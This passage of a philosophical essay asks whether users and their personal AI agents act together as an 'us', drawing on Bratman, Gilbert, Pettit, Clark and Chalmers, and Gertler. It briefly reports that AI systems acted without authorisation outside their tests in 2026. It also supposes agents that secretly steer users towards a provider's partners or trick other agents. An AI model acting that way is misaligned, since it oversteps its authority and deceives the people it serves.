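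The politician and writer Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trustees, insisted that Parliament was an assembly deliberating about the interest of the whole nation, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests." A society of personal agents would be much closer to such a congress. Each agent could serve its user well while none considered the interest of the whole. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, treats representation as a feature of a whole political system, not of any one representative. On that view, a collective would need more than loyal agents to represent people.

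### Whether users do anything together

Perhaps nobody needs to represent the users if they are members of the collective and act through it together. Philosophers disagree about what acting together requires. The usual example comes from Margaret Gilbert, who asks what distinguishes two people walking together from two who just happen to be walking side by side.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adds a stranger to the scene. Two friends walk down Fifth Avenue, and the stranger keeps pace beside them. All three adjust their steps so as not to collide, and all three know it. The friends are nevertheless doing something together that doesn't include him. To explain the difference, Bratman builds a shared intention out of seven ingredients:

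1. Each friend intends that they both walk.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, which rules out dragging the other along by the arm.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together. If one means to drive to New York and the other to take the train, they have to sort it out rather than trick each other.
4. Each is willing to help the other at least a little.
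5. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does.
6. Each responds to what the other intends and does along the way.
7. All of this is out in the open between them.

Mira and Tom, whose agents are planning their joint holiday, could meet all seven conditions while leaving the details to the agents. If Mira's agent tricked Tom's into choosing the coast, the trip would no longer go the way they both intended, even if neither found out.

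Most users are in the stranger's position. The mother of the child with asthma and the owner of a delivery company may each do as well as possible given what the other does, and their agents may efficiently keep out of each other's way, but neither person intends anything that includes the other. The same is true of the two insurers. Each knows what the other is doing and makes the best reply, and Bratman says this sort of coordination falls short of a shared intention. He allows that a group can cause something without being the kind of thing that intends it. On that view, ten million users and their agents might cause rents to rise without having acted together to raise them.

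However, Bratman describes small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, and he leaves law and democracy aside. His conditions are also meant only to be sufficient, so other kinds of shared intention may exist. A country could hardly meet them, since most citizens have never heard of most of the others, yet few people doubt that countries act.

Gilbert's own account extends more easily to large groups. People share a goal, she says, when they are jointly committed to pursuing it as a body. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment* explains that this happens once each person has shown that she is ready to commit herself with the others and everybody knows it. Gilbert applies the idea to conventions and to whole populations' support for their political institutions. Jointly committed people owe it to one another to do their part, and nobody can cancel the commitment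 alone. The commitment can even outlast everyone's private intentions. In one of Gilbert's examples, two hikers agree to climb a hill and each secretly decides to stop halfway. Until one of them brings it up, they still jointly intend to reach the top.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Political Obligation*, people can show that they are ready to commit themselves through their conduct over time, without saying so, provided that the background makes it possible to understand their conduct that way. Someone who wants to call the collective "us" could argue that millions of people have shown this readiness by switching on their agents, paying for them and honouring the deals the agents make.

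Users who honour their agents' deals show that they are ready to be bound by them, and this may commit them to a rule that any deal an agent makes within its authority is binding. If Gilbert is right, that is a real joint commitment, and the others could complain if a user refused to pay. But it doesn't commit users to the combined result of all the deals, just as accepting the rule that promises bind doesn't commit people to every consequence of everybody's promises. And if a user deletes her agent tomorrow, no other user can complain that she has let them down, whereas a friend she abandoned halfway through a walk down Fifth Avenue could.

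This last test depends on Gilbert's view that acting together always creates such obligations. Bratman disagrees, and describes two people who each say "no obligations" but still seem to be singing together. But those singers know what they are doing together. Users who don't know what their agents have agreed, or with whom, don't count as acting together on either philosopher's account.

### Being able to object

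A citizen usually doesn't know everything her government has agreed to either, but she may still have some control over it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, who worked out the discursive dilemma with List, thinks democracy depends on this control. He argues that democracy has an electoral side and a contestatory side, in which citizens can challenge the government's decisions, and that few people would call a regime democratic if it held faultless elections but had no independent courts.

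For Pettit, control is influence that gives a direction to what it affects. Someone who waves his arms in a busy junction influences the traffic, but a police officer who does the same controls it, because her signals direct it. In notes for a lecture, Pettit (2024) lists three kinds of device that give citizens control: constitutional rules that discipline government from within, procedures for contesting what it proposes or decides, and ways of selecting who governs. Citizens can exercise this control directly or indirectly, and it can be active or on standby.

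Under standby control, people can count as controlling their personal agents even if they rarely correct them. Few of the people whose agents wrote opinions for Habermolt ever revised one, but the others may have been in control all along if they could have objected at any time and saw no need to. This holds only if they would have noticed something worth objecting to. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent had little sign that they were getting worse prices, so being able to complain wouldn't have helped them much.

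Agents could also help citizens contest decisions. Pettit says that citizens "or their proxies" may do this, and an agent that had read every planning notice in the county would make an excellent proxy. But if objecting took no effort, officials might receive millions of objections and have to find a way to ignore most of them, as employers do when applications are easy to send.

Pettit's demand is much easier to meet in some collectives than in others. A town assembly has an agenda, a vote and a clerk, so a resident who thinks it has overlooked something knows where to raise it. A company's shareholders can vote out its directors, but its customers can only leave. The tenants' convention has no office. A tenant can contest her own bill, but she can't appeal against a pattern in ten million deals unless somebody, probably a legislature or a court, takes responsibility for it. She could then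 say the convention operated in her name, at least in the way a law does.

### If the agent were part of its user

All of this assumes that an agent and its user are separate. A bolder view is that the agent is part of the user, so its acts are the user's own and no one needs to ask about authority or representation.

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument for something like this. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, so he believed it before he opened the notebook. They conclude that if something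 outside the head works as a belief does, it is a belief, and so Otto's mind extends into the notebook.

The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the four features that Clark and Chalmers think make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. It is a constant in his life, he can consult it without difficulty, he automatically endorses what it says, and the information is there because he endorsed it at some point in the past. A user's own notes about her allergies might pass these tests if she keeps them in her agent and relies on them every day. What the agent infers about her from her purchases fails the last test, because she never endorsed it. A deal the agent made overnight also fails, because she hasn't seen it yet and may not endorse it when she does.

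Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, thinks that even the notebook isn't part of Otto's mind. She imagines Otto programming a robot to carry his information around for him. If the robot holds some of his beliefs, and beliefs can cause behaviour directly, then the robot's movements seem to be Otto's behaviour. If the robot hit him on the knee and made his leg shoot out, that would be something Otto did. Gertler finds this absurd, but someone who holds that a personal agent is part of its user would have to accept it.

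Her next case is closer to accepting terms and conditions. Elsa, tired of some unpleasant beliefs, hands full control of her thoughts to a demon that she mistakes for a virtuous creature. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, she can't help endorsing them, and she agreed to the arrangement in advance. By the four tests, the demon is part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the natural answer is yes. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to reply that the demon simply is part of Elsa, which is consistent. But applied to personal agents, that reply would make betrayal impossible, because even an agent that secretly steered its user towards the provider's partners would count as part of her.

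Gertler also gives Otto a twin, Ingo, who shares the notebook. If the notebook is part of both minds, each belief in it is a single belief that both twins hold, and neither has special access to it. Personal agents that run on one base model would make the problem larger, because the model's habit of taking the first offer would be part of a million people at once, none of whom put it there.

Gertler argues that only thoughts and feelings currently before the mind are strictly part of it. This is hard to accept, because it excludes even Inga's memory of the address from her mind. But one can think Gertler is wrong about memory and still deny that an agent is part of its user. Otto's notebook does nothing until he reads it and decides what to do, whereas a personal agent is useful mainly because it acts without waiting for its user. Even if every agent were part of its user, the collective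 would be many larger people rather than one "us", and two insurers extended in this way could drop human review just as before.

### Who answers for the result

If the users haven't acted together, someone may still be responsible for what happened. Companies are the usual test case, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether they are agents. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of its staff into a decision of the company, which is therefore an agent in its own right. Manuel Velasquez replied that every act begins with some member of the company. In his view, people may treat a company as if it had intentions, as the law does, but only its members have minds and so can intend anything.

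Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible, but a collective with a procedure for making decisions can. An assembly of agents has such a procedure, so the town can answer for the road it builds. The market in which the tenants' convention arose has rules for each deal but none for deciding on the overall result, so on Held's view the market can't be blamed for that result. On Velasquez's view, we would have to look for individuals who are to blame.

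It may be hard to agree on who those people are. Fourie writes that nobody has attributed the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic acted without authorisation outside their tests, to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests. If attribution is difficult with one company and one set of systems, it will be harder with ten million users. Fourie suggests asking whether an AI system could itself bear legal duties, without anyone having to think of it as a moral being. The law already treats companies this way. But a court can seize a company's assets, and an agent would need assets too, or the penalty would fall on nobody.

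Calling the collective "us" can also excuse the people who shaped it. The company that trained the base model chose what its agents do when users give no instructions, and whoever runs the marketplace chose its rules. They had far more say in the convention than any tenant did. Runciman warns that the more states and companies resemble us, the more we should look for the differences, or we risk failing to hold them responsible for choices they make on our behalf. We could also make the opposite mistake of excusing individuals. A landlord who told his agent to push the cost of cancellations on to tenants can't blame the market.

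### Whom "us" includes

Everyone at the New York dinner was a founder or investor, and at least eight of the 22 guests had no agent in the chatroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes what is left out, the opinions and interests that nobody voices, among the components of representation. In a society of personal agents, this includes the interests of anyone without an agent. Krier proposes subsidised agents, which could reach adults who can't afford one, but somebody would still have to decide who was entitled to them.

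A vote can't settle that decision, because every vote assumes an answer to the question of who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and it has no procedural solution. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering a factory, and another 400 people who live downriver want a say. The town votes 600 to 400 against including them. If the people downriver had also voted, all in favor of being included, the result would have been 800 to 600 in favor. Each electorate would approve its own membership, and a further vote on which of the two should decide would raise the same question of who may vote.

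A common proposal is to include everyone the decision affects. Because this is a moral principle rather than a procedure, it doesn't need an earlier vote on who gets to vote, but it is circular in another way. A park would affect nobody downriver, while the factory would affect all 400 people there, so who should vote depends on the agenda, which somebody has already set. For decisions that affect too many people to consult, the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest representing discourses, the main ways of thinking about an issue, instead of individuals. Agents could do this fairly well, since a thousand agents with the same point of view wouldn't need a thousand seats, but someone would still have to choose which discourses to represent.

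Children, future people and animals raise a different problem, because they can't instruct an agent even if they have one. Hobbes thought nearly anything can have a representative, such as an overseer for a bridge or a guardian for a child. But a bridge can't authorize its overseer, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or the state. A child can authorize what her guardian did only later, if she grows up and judges it reasonable.

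That gives children a way to become part of "us", though only later. People born a century from now could also look back and approve or object, but their judgement would not be fully independent, because the collective would have helped to shape the culture from which they learned what is reasonable. Chickens will never be able to judge what their agent does. The agent could still be very useful to them, but both its authority and its idea of what chickens want would come from people.

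None of them would be authors of what the collective did, so they would share none of the blame for it, but they could still have claims on it. As Fourie notes, a child can hold legal rights long before she can sign a contract, and some jurisdictions give animals limited legal standing. Their interests therefore bear on whether the collective behaves well, even where its acts are clearly not theirs.
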